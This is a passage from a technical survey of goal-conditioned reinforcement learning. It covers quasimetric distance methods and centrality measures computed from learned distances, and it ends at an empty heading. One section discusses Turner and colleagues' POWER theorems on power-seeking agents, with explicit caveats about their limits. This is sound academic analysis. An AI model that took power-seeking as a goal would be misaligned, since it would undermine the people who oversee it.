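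Random outcomes are a more serious problem for the method. Suppose an agent in A can also leap, which takes it to D one time in a hundred and otherwise leaves it in A. Walking to D takes 4 steps, and leaping until it works takes 100 on average. Once a single successful leap is in the buffer, QRL must keep d(A, D) at or below 1, as if the agent could choose the outcome of each leap. Wang and colleagues' code limits the average squared violation of the constraint instead of each violation, which may reduce the effect of rare outcomes. QRL also did well on robot-arm tasks from camera images, where missing information makes the dynamics look somewhat random, but it did badly on OGBench's "teleport" mazes, which are random by design, as the next method's results show.

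### Separating chance from choice

A distance that copes with randomness should take the best case over the agent's actions and the average over the world's responses. Temporal metric distillation (TMD), which Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, proposed, does this with a network that measures distances from state-action pairs as well as from states. An MRN supplies the triangle inequality, and training adds two conditions:

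d(s, (s, a)) = 0

exp(−d((s, a), g)) = γ · E[exp(−d(s′, g))]

The first condition means that committing to an action takes no time. Together with the triangle inequality, it implies d(s, g) ≤ d((s, a), g) for every action, so the distance from a state is at most the distance after its best action. The second condition averages over the states s′ that the action may lead to. For the leap at γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.9 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.656) = 0.594, which corresponds to a distance of 4.95 steps. Walking takes 4 steps, so d(A, D) stays at 4.

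The 2025 paper proves that repeatedly enforcing these conditions, starting from the distances of any policy that tries every action in every state, converges to the optimal successor distance. In practice, training adds the two conditions to a contrastive loss with a weight ζ. The paper recommends keeping ζ constant during training and choosing a larger value when you expect more randomness or more need to combine trips. The learned distances then lie somewhere between those of the recorded agents and the optimal ones, and it is hard to tell where.

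TMD generally had higher success rates than its relatives on OGBench, but it was not the best method on every task. In a teleport maze for the four-legged robot, TMD succeeded in 50% of attempts, contrastive learning in 20% and QRL in 2%. In a teleport maze for a simple point robot, TMD succeeded in 29%, QRL in 9% and contrastive learning in 4%, but plain imitation succeeded in 32% and a value-learning method without any quasimetric structure in 44%. On tasks that require little combining of trips, ordinary contrastive learning was often as good as TMD or better. In a giant maze seen through a camera, for example, contrastive learning succeeded in 47% of attempts and TMD in 40%.

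Zheng and colleagues drop the contrastive loss altogether. Their method, multistep quasimetric estimation (MQE), picks a waypoint w that lies k steps ahead on a recorded trajectory and trains the network toward

exp(−d((s, a), g)) = E[γ^k · exp(−d(w, g))]

MQE keeps the condition that committing to an action takes no time. Long jumps carry information across a large maze much faster than single steps. In a giant humanoid maze, the success rate was 0% with single steps only and 27% with the recommended mixture of step lengths. Averaged over all the OGBench datasets tested, MQE succeeded in 36% of attempts. The best earlier method, which splits the task between two levels of policy, reached 19%, TMD 13%, QRL 10% and contrastive learning 6%. On a maze 1.5 times as large in each dimension as any in the benchmark, with training trajectories only 4 meters long, MQE reached 28% and no other method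 exceeded 0.5%.

MQE was also tested on a real robot arm, which was trained on recordings of single object movements and then had to do several in a row. MQE placed two objects in 10 of 15 attempts and four objects in 2 of 15. The next-best method succeeded in 6 and 0 attempts, respectively.

Despite this success, the distances are less useful as a map, because the recorded agents chose the actions between s and w and their detours end up in the distances. Zheng and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data, which is much weaker than TMD's guarantee of optimal distances. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) adds that such methods assume more structure than ordinary temporal-difference learning and can perform poorly when the assumption is wrong. Distances from a mixture of recorded behaviors need not form a quasimetric, so this concern applies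 to any quasimetric network fitted to them.

### Describing a goal by its column

The dual goal representations of Park and colleagues describe a goal by its temporal distances from every state. In the six-state world, goal D is represented by D's column of the table. The column depends only on how the world works, so two camera images of the same place under different lighting have the same column. Park and colleagues prove this for worlds in which each image belongs to a single underlying state.

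They first tried this with exact distances in a puzzle called Lights Out, where pressing a button flips its color and those of its neighbors. They described each board by its distances from 64 randomly chosen boards. Even the distances from all boards would only identify the board, without adding information about it, yet agents learned faster and reached goals more often with this description.

For larger worlds, Park and colleagues train a value function of the form φ(s) · ψ(g) by temporal differences and give the policy ψ(g) as its description of the goal. Over 13 OGBench tasks with state observations, this raised average success from 34% with raw goals to 41%. Viswanath, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mollified Value Learning*, list 44% for raw goals and 49% for the dual representation over 15 tasks. These figures are weak evidence of replication, because the OGBench entries for both methods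 match Park and colleagues' numbers. On the three simulated kitchen tasks that *Mollified Value Learning* added, the dual representation matched raw goals on two and did worse on one.

An inner product can approximate any function of a state and a goal, so it can represent one-way steps, but it can also represent distances that violate the triangle inequality. Reading a row of the map from such a network requires φ(s), and reading a column requires ψ(g). The values must also be converted to distances. With a reward of −1 per step until arrival, which Park and colleagues use in practice, the value is −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a goal 400 steps away has a value of −98.2 and one 500 steps away −99.3. For distant goals, a small error in the value therefore becomes a large error in the distance, so the far parts of the map are the least reliable.

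### What a symmetric embedding does to the trap

Some methods use a simpler form, d(s, g) = ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖, where φ maps each state to a point and d is the straight-line distance between points. Hilbert representations, which researchers use to pretrain general-purpose policies, have this form. So does METRA, a method for discovering skills, which keeps the points of neighboring states at most 1 apart and spreads the rest out.

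Straight-line distance is the same in both directions. The agent can step from H to T, so METRA's constraint puts the two points at most 1 apart, which makes the distance from T back to H at most 1 as well. If the embedding reproduced every other distance correctly, the row for T would change as follows.

| from T to | A | B | H | C | D | T | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true distance | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | ∞ |
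| symmetric embedding | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

The totals for A and D are 13. On this map, the trap appears as an ordinary side room, better connected than either end of the corridor. A method that fits both directions by regression would instead learn a distance between the two values, making the trap look escapable and the step into it look long.

The hub remains a problem even if we make the trap escapable. B, C and T would then each be one step from H and two steps from one another. In ordinary space, two points that are each 1 away from H can be 2 apart only if they lie on opposite sides of it, and three points cannot all be opposite one another. The best even arrangement places them 120 degrees apart around H, which leaves them only 1.73 from one another. Symmetric embeddings in ordinary space therefore shorten distances around a hub, where accuracy matters most for finding central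 states.

Two experiments measured how much a symmetric distance hurts performance at reaching goals. Wang and colleagues trained one with the QRL objective on the hill problem. It matched the quasimetric at reaching the top (96.1 against 95.9) but did worse on the nine varied states (73.3 against 85.6). Park and colleagues found average success of 38% with a symmetric form and 42% with the inner product, though the symmetric form did better on one task, rearranging everyday objects (82% against 71%). In most of these mazes and manipulation tasks the agent can undo its actions, so the four-point gap is weak evidence about worlds with traps.

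### Choosing a method when the aim is to read the map

| Method | Whose distances | Random outcomes | One-way steps | Triangle inequality built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive critic minus self-score | the recorded agents' | averaged | yes | no |
| Contrastive metric distillation | the recorded agents', shortened by joining trips | averaged | yes | yes |
| QRL | the shortest possible | treated as choices | yes | yes |
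| TMD | in theory, the best achievable | averaged | yes | yes |
| MQE | between the recorded agents' and the best | averaged | yes | yes |
| Dual representation (inner product) | roughly the best achievable | averaged | yes | no |
| Symmetric embedding | depends on the training | depends on the training | no | yes |

To find out what an existing agent has learned, it is better to subtract the self-score from the agent's own critic than to fit a new quasimetric network to the same data, because the new network may learn distances that the agent never did. Distilling the critic into a metric residual network (MRN) removes every violation of the triangle inequality. Those violations are evidence about the agent, so it is worth counting them before distilling. The self-score is the critic's score for the goal when the goal is also the current state. If the goal specifies only part of a state,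 such as a robot's position without its joint angles, one has to fill in the rest and should check that the distances do not depend much on the values chosen.

The choice of method for mapping the world itself depends mostly on whether outcomes are random. If they are deterministic and the data covers the world well, QRL has the clearest guarantee, and its distances are measured directly in steps. QRL is a reasonable choice for simple bodies. In a giant maze with a point robot, it succeeded in 69% of attempts, well above TMD's 40% and close to MQE's 73%. With a humanoid in a maze of the same size, its success rate fell to 0.4%. If outcomes are random, TMD is the better choice in theory, subject to the caveat about ζ.

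Success at reaching goals is a poor way to choose between maps. On the hill problem, ordinary Q-learning with a quasimetric network scored 85.5 on the nine states, matching QRL, although its distances missed finer details of the true distances. *NFTR* (2026) uses the triangle inequality to pick good sub-goals and deliberately does not require the distances to be accurate.

Some additions that help agents reach goals would damage the map. Viswanath and colleagues add a penalty when a state's distance to the goal exceeds a nearby point's by more than the straight-line gap between the two. They generate the nearby points by adding random noise to the state, whether or not the agent can move there. The penalty raised average success with dual representations from 49% to 55%. But if T lies physically next to H, it pulls the distances out of the trap down toward those of H. Eikonal-QRL, a 2026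 variant of QRL by Giammarino and Qureshi, has the same weakness because, as Yamada and colleagues point out, it assumes that the agent can move equally fast in every direction from every state.

Few papers compare the learned maps directly. Zheng and colleagues plotted the distances that six methods learned to one goal in a large maze. The distances from contrastive metric distillation looked much like straight-line distances that ignored the walls. Those from contrastive learning and QRL had many artifacts, those from TMD had a few, and those from MQE looked right. These are judgments by eye about a single goal, with no measured error, so they should not outweigh a test in one's own environment. A better test compares the learned distances, in both directions, with true distances that one can work out for a few dozen pairs of states, including at least one pair joined by a step the agent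 cannot undo.

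## Computing how central a state is from the learned distance

A state's out-closeness is computed by averaging its row of the reachability map, which holds the learned distances from it to other states, and its in-closeness by averaging its column, which holds the distances from other states to it. When some steps are irreversible, a state can be central by one measure and peripheral by the other.

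### From distances to centrality

1. Choose the states to rank and a set of goals, perhaps a few hundred in a large world. Use the same goals for every state, so that the luck of the draw does not favor some states over others.
2. Compute the distance in steps from every state to every goal. For a contrastive critic, this means applying the self-score correction and dividing by log(1/γ).
3. Turn each distance d into γ^d and average over the goals. The result is the state's out-closeness.
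4. Compute the distances in the other direction, from the same reference states to the state in question, and average γ^d again. The result is its in-closeness.
5. For betweenness, count the pairs (s, g) for which the state w lies on a shortest path, which is when d(s, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, g).
6. If the world is small enough, find the true distances by searching its graph, repeat the arithmetic and compare.

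With 1,000 states and 256 goals, out-closeness requires 256,000 scores. Betweenness over all pairs of goals requires about 65 million sums, so it is the only step that takes much computation.

Here are the results for the six-state world at γ = 0.9.

| state | out-closeness | in-closeness | pairs it lies between (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | 0.804 | 0.683 | 0 |
| B, C | 0.858 | 0.723 | 7 |
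| H | 0.887 | 0.737 | 12 |
| T | 0.167 | 0.830 | 0 |

For example, the out-closeness of H is (0.81 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.9)/6 = 0.887. Since γ^d is the best achievable occupancy, if an agent starts in H, draws one of the six goals at random, takes the shortest path and stays at the goal, it has an 88.7% chance of being there when we stop it at a random step.

T is the easiest state to reach, but it is a trap, so no other state can be reached from it. Five other states lead to T, while only four lead to H, because T does not lead to H. Averaging the two directions would hide this difference by giving T a middling 0.498. Papers also differ on which direction "closeness" refers to. *Axioms for Centrality* (Boldi and Vigna, 2013) uses incoming distances, which corresponds to in-closeness, while *Graph-Based Analysis and Visualisation of Mobility Data* (2023) defines both versions.

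For betweenness, the 25 pairs are the ordered pairs of different states where the agent can get from the first to the second. H is an intermediate state on the eight trips between {A, B} and {C, D} and on the four trips from those states to T. A learned distance never satisfies the equation in step 5 exactly, so the test needs some slack. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks midpoints in a small maze by accepting states whose distances to both ends are within one unit of half the trip, which allows up to two steps of slack in total. In the six-state world, two steps of slack would raise the counts to 16 for H, 14 for B and 7 for A, and the hub would hardly stand out. Any slack below two steps gives the exact counts, because every detour in this world adds an even number of steps.

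In open spaces, the test in step 5 has another problem: it counts all cells on a shortest path equally, however many shortest paths pass through them. Betweenness is usually defined, as in *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (2020), by the fraction of shortest paths between two states that pass through a third. On a 3-by-3 grid, there are six shortest paths from one corner to the opposite one. Four pass through the center and only one through each of the other corners. In open rooms one should therefore count paths, which is possible once one knows which states are one step apart.

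### Out-closeness as the average value of many goals

Turner and colleagues define a state's POWER as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E_R [ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function, V*_R(s) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from s, and E_R averages over some distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the factor (1 − γ) keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

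Suppose each reward function pays 1 in a single state and nothing elsewhere, and that all n states are equally likely to be the one that pays. If the agent can wait at its goal, the best value for a goal d steps away is γ^d/(1 − γ). Substituting this into the formula gives

POWER(s) = [ out-closeness(s) − (1 − γ)/n ] / γ

In the six-state world, POWER is therefore 0.967 for H, 0.935 for B and C, 0.875 for A and D, and 0.167 for T. The formula only shifts and rescales out-closeness, so the two rank states identically. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar quantity to measure how much an action disrupts the environment. It defines the reachability of y from x as the largest achievable average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps to y, and averages changes in reachability over all states.

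The theorems about POWER say that if one state's options contain a copy of another's, the state with more options has at least as much POWER for "most" reward functions. Here "most" means that, for any reward function, the result holds for at least half of the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states. The theorems apply to H and T because an agent at H can stay put, as it can at T, and can also do much else. They don't apply to H and A, because neither state's options contain a copy of the other's. The agent can walk through four new states in a row from A but not from H, and it has three neighbors to choose from at H but only one at A. Ranking the hub above the end of the corridor therefore requires the calculation above, with its particular choice of rewards.

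Another theorem shows that agents maximizing long-run average reward tend to end up in larger sets of final states. Here the agent can settle in any of the six states, and if their rewards all differ, T is the best place to settle in only one of every six reassignments of those rewards. Most reward functions therefore give an agent outside the trap a reason to avoid it. But H is also the best place in only one of six, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an agent to linger at a hub. Turner and colleagues make the same point about a robot in a room, which would tend not to idle at the center, though it may well pass through there.

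Higher POWER also does not necessarily make an action more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's small examples, with rewards drawn independently and uniformly, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3. The action with more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest. The main theorems also assume optimal policies in finite, fully observed worlds, and the paper notes that they do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the results to a wide range of decision procedures that one can redirect by changing their parameters. The extended results still describe how many goals favor an action, so they do not establish what any particular agent pursues.

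For a learned map, a more useful definition appears in the 2021 version's appendix, which replaces the optimal value with the value of the policy the agent would actually follow for each reward function. Turner and colleagues motivate it with a state from which only two of an astronomical number of actions lead somewhere valuable. An agent that can't find those actions gains nothing from them. Out-closeness is more like this definition when computed from distances that describe the recorded agents, and more like the original when computed from shortest-path distances. A state can rank high under shortest-path distances but low under the recorded agents' distances if those agents have not learned to use its exits.

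### Averaging the raw contrastive score

Averaging the critic's raw score, log p(g | s) − log p(g), without converting it to a distance gives a result that depends on the distribution of goals one averages over. Suppose three goals are equally common. From state X, the agent's future is spread evenly over them. From state Y, it spends 80% of its future at the first goal and 10% at each of the others.

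| state | future | scores for the three goals | average over goals | average over the state's own future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.88, −1.20, −1.20 | −0.51 | +0.46 |

X ranks above Y in one column and below it in the other. Both columns are, up to sign, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(P ‖ Q) is the average under P of log(P/Q). It is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q are the same. Averaging over goals gives −KL(p(g) ‖ p(g | s)). Averaging over the state's own future gives KL(p(g | s) ‖ p(g)), which grows as the future narrows. The trap T has only one possible future, so with six equally common goals it would score log 6 = 1.79 on this second average, the highest possible value. Using this average as a measure of centrality would therefore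 make the trap the hub.

This mistake is easy to make, because averaging over the future is the natural thing to do with recorded trajectories. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) average over the future deliberately and flip the sign, rewarding agents for reaching states whose futures are hard to predict. When they used −KL(p(g) ‖ p(g | s)) as the reward instead, the agents explored much worse.

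Flipping the sign makes both averages prefer X to Y, but they still disagree about unreachable goals. Suppose state Z has the future (0.5, 0.5, 0). Its divergence over its own future is 0.41, so it ranks above Y after the sign flip. Its average over goals is minus infinity because it cannot reach one of them. The log p(g) term cannot change how states rank in the average over goals, but it can in the average over a state's own future, where states whose futures contain rare goals score higher.

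Undoing the logarithm does not help. The average over goals of p(g | s)/p(g) is the sum of p(g | s), which is 1 for every state because the agent is always somewhere. The rows of γ^d in the six-state world can have different sums only because each entry assumes a different policy, one for each goal. The self-score correction solves the problem for a single recorded behavior by replacing the share of time spent at a goal with a discounted arrival time.

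### What distorts the result

Centrality depends on how the goals are weighted. Suppose half of the goals in the six-state world are A and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining five states. A's out-closeness then rises to 0.882, ahead of B at 0.875 and H at 0.856, so A, at the end of the corridor, becomes the most central state. POWER also depends on the reward distribution. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution that rewards only an inescapable state gives that state the highest POWER.

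Goals sampled from the replay buffer reflect where the agents went, while goals sampled evenly from the world's states reflect the world's layout. A test of whether training rewarded moving toward a state should average over the goals the agent pursued in training. Reporting the ranking for more than one goal distribution would show whether an apparent hub depends on which distribution is used.

The discount factor γ also affects which state ranks as most central. Network scientists call the sum of γ^d over other states "decay centrality". *Centrality Measures in Networks* (2016) explains that this sum becomes proportional to the number of direct neighbors as γ goes to 0 and approaches the number of reachable states as γ goes to 1. *On Decay Centrality* (Tsakas, 2016) proves that the top state has the most neighbors when γ is low and the smallest total distance to the others when γ is high.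 In simulations, the vast majority of networks had a single value of γ at which the top state switched from meeting the first criterion to meeting the second.

In a small example, a room has three closets and a door to the first room of a five-room corridor. The room with closets has four neighbors, and its distances to the other states add up to 18. The first corridor room has two neighbors, but its distances add up to 17. As γ rises past about 0.81, the state with the higher out-closeness switches from the room with closets to the first corridor room.

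The ranking of states by in-closeness can also change with γ. In the six-state world, T is the easiest state to reach when γ is above 0.71, and H is the easiest when γ is lower. At the usual training value of γ = 0.99, H's out-closeness is 0.988 and A's is 0.979, so a critic would need errors well under 1% to tell the hub from the end of the corridor. T's stays at 0.167. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, two states that can reach each other in one step differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ. High discount factors are therefore mostly useful for finding traps, and lower ones for finding hubs. In a deterministic world, one can choose γ after training, since distances in steps do not depend on it.

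Learned distances are usually worst for faraway goals. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models this with random errors proportional to the distance. Under that model, a 10% error shifts an entry γ^d by at most about 0.037 at any distance, because discounting shrinks the far entries faster than their errors grow. The average of γ^d is therefore fairly robust, whereas the least reliable entries dominate an average of the distances. Betweenness is the most sensitive to these errors, because it subtracts large numbers. For a 100-step trip with a waypoint in the middle, errors of 10 steps on the whole and 5 on each half combine to about 12 steps, so a state 5 steps off the route is hard to tell from one on it.

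These errors need not cancel out over many goals, because some are consistently in one direction. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, explain that methods which pick the best of several noisy value estimates favor overestimates, then build further estimates on them. This makes faraway goals look too close and inflates out-closeness. Distances measured along recorded routes instead err by being too long. Jeon and Lee prove that a route's excess length is at least the sum of the excess lengths of its two halves, so the excess can only accumulate.

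Their own method repeatedly halves each recorded route and learns the short pieces first. A 4,000-step route then takes 12 rounds of combination, where standard methods may need thousands. A further training objective finds shortcuts between routes. On the five hardest long-distance tasks in their tests, the method's average score was 64, compared with a previous best of 55. In a giant humanoid maze, its distances to one goal were close to optimal, but they did not use these distances to compute centrality.

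The older definition of closeness, the reciprocal of the summed distances, handles unreachable goals worst. One infinite distance makes the sum infinite, so every state that cannot reach all the others scores zero. A common fix is to leave unreachable goals out of the sum, but Boldi and Vigna show that this strongly favors states with few connections. *Computing top-k Closeness Centrality Faster in Unweighted Graphs* (2017) gives the extreme case, a state whose only exit leads to a dead end. If the trap T had a second chamber behind it, also with no way back, T's distances would add up to 1 and those of the hub H to 9, so T would count as nine times as central as H.

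Boldi and Vigna recommend harmonic centrality, which sums 1/d, so unreachable goals count as zero. Averaging γ^d has the same advantage if the learned distances out of a trap are long enough. If a network estimates 100 steps from the trap T to every other state, then at γ = 0.9, γ^d is almost zero for each of those states, and the out-closeness of T is 0.167. At γ = 0.99, γ^d is 0.366 for each, and the out-closeness rises to 0.47.

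The opposite error is to treat a reachable goal as unreachable because no trajectory happened to connect the two states. In a maze experiment in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 3,000 random trajectories of 50 steps connected only 14% of start-goal pairs. Averaging the recorded distances alone would set the other 86% to zero. The experiment filled the gaps by repeatedly replacing each distance with the shortest sum of two others until no distance changed. This works in a small table, but if the entries are noisy, it also selects the ones that are too short, the problem Jeon and Lee describe.

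### Checking against exact values

In a maze made of cells, a breadth-first search gives the true distances, from which the true centralities can be computed. Researchers usually check only the distances, most often by rank correlation, which is 1 when the learned distances order all pairs of states correctly. Sakib and colleagues also sort the pairs by distance and compute the correlation within each quarter, which can reveal errors among nearby or faraway pairs that the overall correlation misses. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) adds linear correlation and a measure of how much the ratio of learned to true distance varies, and its tests include worlds with one-way steps.

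None of these measures guarantees the right centralities. If a critic's distances in the world with the closets are all exactly three times too long, both correlations are perfect and the ratio never varies. But tripling the distances has the same effect as lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.729, which makes the wrong room come out as more central. One should check the scale of the distances against a few known trips, and then compare the centralities themselves.

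Many published checks also cover one goal at a time. In *ChronoSRL* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot starts from every free cell of a maze and heads for a fixed goal. The learned distance had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the steps remaining until arrival. Without the method's geometric training losses, the correlation was negative. In a second maze, the correlation was still 0.62 after removing the effect of straight-line distance, so the critic had learned more than straight-line distance. This is good evidence about distances to a single goal. Out-closeness depends on the distances from a state to all other states, and a critic could be accurate for the goal tested and wrong for others.

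Even an exact search for shortest paths between maze cells ignores a robot's dynamics, as *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) notes. The paper compared representations with these paths. Across four kinds of representation, average correlations of 0.66, 0.53, 0.32 and 0.27 corresponded to success scores of 39, 36, 31 and 26. But a robot lying on its back at a junction occupies the same cell as one standing there, and it may be much further from every goal. A search over cells can therefore confirm that a critic has learned the maze's layout, but not that it has learned which body positions are traps.

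## When central states are also the states with most control

Central states matter to AI researchers partly because an agent in a well-connected state has more influence over what happens next. Empowerment, a quantity from information theory, measures that influence without using distances.

### Counting the futures an agent can choose

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed the measure in 2005. They treat the agent's actions as a message sent into the world and what it later observes as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the largest number of bits that can get through:

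empowerment_n(s) = max over p(a₁, …, a_n) of I(a₁, …, a_n ; s_n)

Here I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the actions reduces our uncertainty about the state after n steps. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing action sequences at random, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do from s, regardless of what it actually does.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that, in a deterministic world, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states it can reach. Knowing the actions removes all uncertainty about the final state, so the mutual information equals the uncertainty about that state before the actions are known. This uncertainty is largest when the agent picks one route to each reachable state and chooses evenly among the routes. When outcomes are random, an agent can reach many states and still have little control.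 If every action in a room moved the agent at random to one of the same four other rooms, it could reach four states, but its empowerment would be zero.

In the six-state world, an agent in H can be in H, B, C or T after one step, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The other values follow the same way.

| state | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 2 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
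| B, C | 1.58 | 2.32 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| A, D | 1 | 1.58 | 2.32 | 2.58 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One-step empowerment ranks the states in the same order as out-closeness. From four steps on, every state except T has the same empowerment, because the agent can reach all six states from any of them. Empowerment then still identifies the trap but no longer the hub. Salge and colleagues call the general problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do anything from anywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another.

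Between these extremes, the state with the most empowerment can depend on the horizon. In the earlier example of a room with three closets and a door to a five-room corridor, the room with the closets has the most empowerment at one step, since the agent can be in five places. At two steps, the first corridor room has the most, with seven reachable places. At three steps, the second corridor room has the most, because it is the only one from which the agent can reach all nine states. Out-closeness ranks the first corridor room above the second at every discount factor. The rankings differ because n-step empowerment counts everything within n steps equally and ignores everything beyond.

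### What the early experiments found

The first test used a maze on a 10-by-10 grid, where the agent could step in four directions or stay put. Five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable squares). On open ground, the agent could reach 61 squares. Klyubin and colleagues found that a square's empowerment fell as its average distance to all the other squares rose. This is useful because an agent can compute five-step empowerment from its surroundings, but it would need to know the whole maze to compute the average distance.

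In *On Preferred States of Agents* (2008), Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv compared empowerment with closeness centrality, the reciprocal of the summed distances, in two much larger worlds. The first was a grid with a box that the agent could push, where each state includes the box's position. Going 30 steps from the start generated a graph of 419,121 states. Cutting off an infinite grid could distort closeness, so they also tried cutoffs at 20 and 25 steps and found nearly the same ranking. The second world was an artificial network of 400,000 nodes with a few very well-connected hubs.

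Empowerment and closeness correlated strongly in both worlds, but only at suitable horizons. When the box was too far for the agent to reach in n steps, empowerment was the same everywhere, while closeness still varied. In the network, when the horizon was too long, the agent could reach almost any node from any other, so nearly all nodes had the same empowerment.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent can perceive. Salge and colleagues describe four versions of the box world. When the agent could push the box and see it, empowerment was highest near the box, because different paths to the same square left the box in different places. When it could push the box but not see it, empowerment was the same everywhere. When the agent could not push the box, empowerment was lower near it, whether or not the agent could see it. Likewise, a critic trained on goals that specify only a robot's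 position could accurately represent the robot's control over its position but contain no information about its control over objects.

All these worlds were deterministic and fairly uniform, so the correlation may not hold in other worlds. Salge and colleagues point out that a region beyond the agent's horizon may follow quite different rules, and they wrote in 2013 that nobody had characterized the worlds where the correlation holds.

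### What has been proved

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, give proofs that also cover random outcomes. They change the definition of empowerment in two ways. First, the agent chooses among skills, which are policies that can react to what happens along the way, instead of among fixed action sequences. Second, the outcome is the agent's state at a random stopping time, as in the discounted occupancy, instead of its state after exactly n steps.

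They also distinguish potential empowerment from effective empowerment, which researchers often confuse. Potential empowerment is the largest mutual information between skill and outcome that any set of skills could achieve from a state. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that one particular set of skills does achieve. In their example, a hiker on a peak with many trails leading down has high potential empowerment, and exercises it by walking down whichever trail someone names.

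For a state with K exits, each leading to its own dead end, potential empowerment is γ log₂ K. With four exits and γ = 0.9, it is 1.8 bits instead of 2. This is because one time in ten we stop the agent before it has moved, and then we can't tell from its position which skill it chose.

#### Empowerment as a radius

Let P(s) be the set of all discounted occupancies that some policy can achieve from s. Ji and colleagues prove that

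potential empowerment(s) = min over q of max over p in P(s) of KL(p ‖ q)

Here q is any distribution over states, and KL is the divergence from the previous section. We can picture P(s) as a region and the best q as its center, the point with the smallest distance to the farthest part of the region. Potential empowerment is that distance, the region's radius. For one-step futures from H, the best q is spread evenly over H, B, C and T, and each of the four possible futures diverges from it by log₂ 4 = 2 bits. From T there is only one possible future, so the radius is zero.

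The paper concludes that empowered states are central, meaning that their possible futures are spread widely around a central distribution over future states. This center is not a place where the agent can stand. The theorem does not relate the spread to the average distance to other states, and the two do not match in the room with the closets.

#### Empowerment as time saved

A second result is closer to distances because it counts the attempts needed to reach a state. Suppose an agent repeatedly starts from s and stops at a random time, until it stops in a given state g. If it picks a skill at random on each attempt, the expected number of attempts is 1/p(g | s). If it commits to one skill z, the expected number is 1/p(g | s, z). The average difference between the logarithms of these numbers is exactly the mutual information. For one-step futures from H, an agent that moves at random needs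 four attempts on average to land in T, and an agent committed to stepping into T needs one. The difference in logarithms is log₂ 4, or 2 bits again.

These "times" count attempts, each of which restarts from s. Ji and colleagues also analyze an agent that never restarts and draws a new skill at every random stopping time. Its effective empowerment equals the average amount by which committing to the first skill reduces the successor distance, with time counted in skills instead of steps. Empowerment can therefore be written in terms of a distance like the one a contrastive critic learns. But both distances depend on an agent that keeps redrawing its skills, so they can't be read directly from a map of the world's shortest paths.

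#### Doors and keys

The attempt-counting identity holds for every state, so it does not show that bottleneck states are highly empowered, although the paper presents it as a proof of this. The evidence about bottlenecks comes from small grid worlds, where the researchers sampled hundreds of extreme behaviors from each starting square and computed how much information an agent could transmit by choosing among them. They did not try every behavior, so the results are lower bounds.

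In an open 5-by-5 grid, the center had the most potential empowerment. In an 8-by-8 grid divided by a wall with one opening, the opening was a high point at discount factors of both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95 when it was in the middle of the wall. When the opening was in a corner, the high points were the middles of the two sides at γ = 0.5 and the opening at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.5 the agent usually stops within a step or two, so a distant opening adds little to its choices.

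Another grid had a key at the top of a hallway, and the agent could enter parts of the grid only while carrying it. The most empowered state was being at the center of the grid with the key. The state includes whether the agent holds the key, so two states can differ greatly in empowerment even when the agent is on the same square. An agent rewarded for occupying empowered states first fetched the key and then walked to the center. An agent told to reach a square in the hallway has no such reason to fetch the key.

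### Does control help with unknown tasks?

Salge and colleagues stated a hypothesis that empowerment, although it refers to no task, produces behavior that helps with a range of tasks. Ji and colleagues prove a limited version. Each state receives a random reward from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same variance everywhere, equal to the number of states. The agent sees the rewards and picks the best of the skills it has already learned. If J(s) is the expected reward of that best skill, averaged over the random rewards, then

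J(s) ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

Here I is the effective empowerment in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats), so J is at least about half of I. The proof uses the fact that the best skill does at least as well as any single skill and the average of all of them. The expected gap between a skill and the average grows with how much their occupancies differ, and mutual information gives a lower bound on that difference.

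The lower bound can be far below the true value. If we count only where the skills end up, the bound for a state with four exits into four dead ends is 0.69, while the actual value is 2.06. With 100 exits, the bound is 2.28 and the actual value is about 25. In the paper's experiments, too, the bound was most informative when the agent had strong control over a few outcomes.

#### Ranking states

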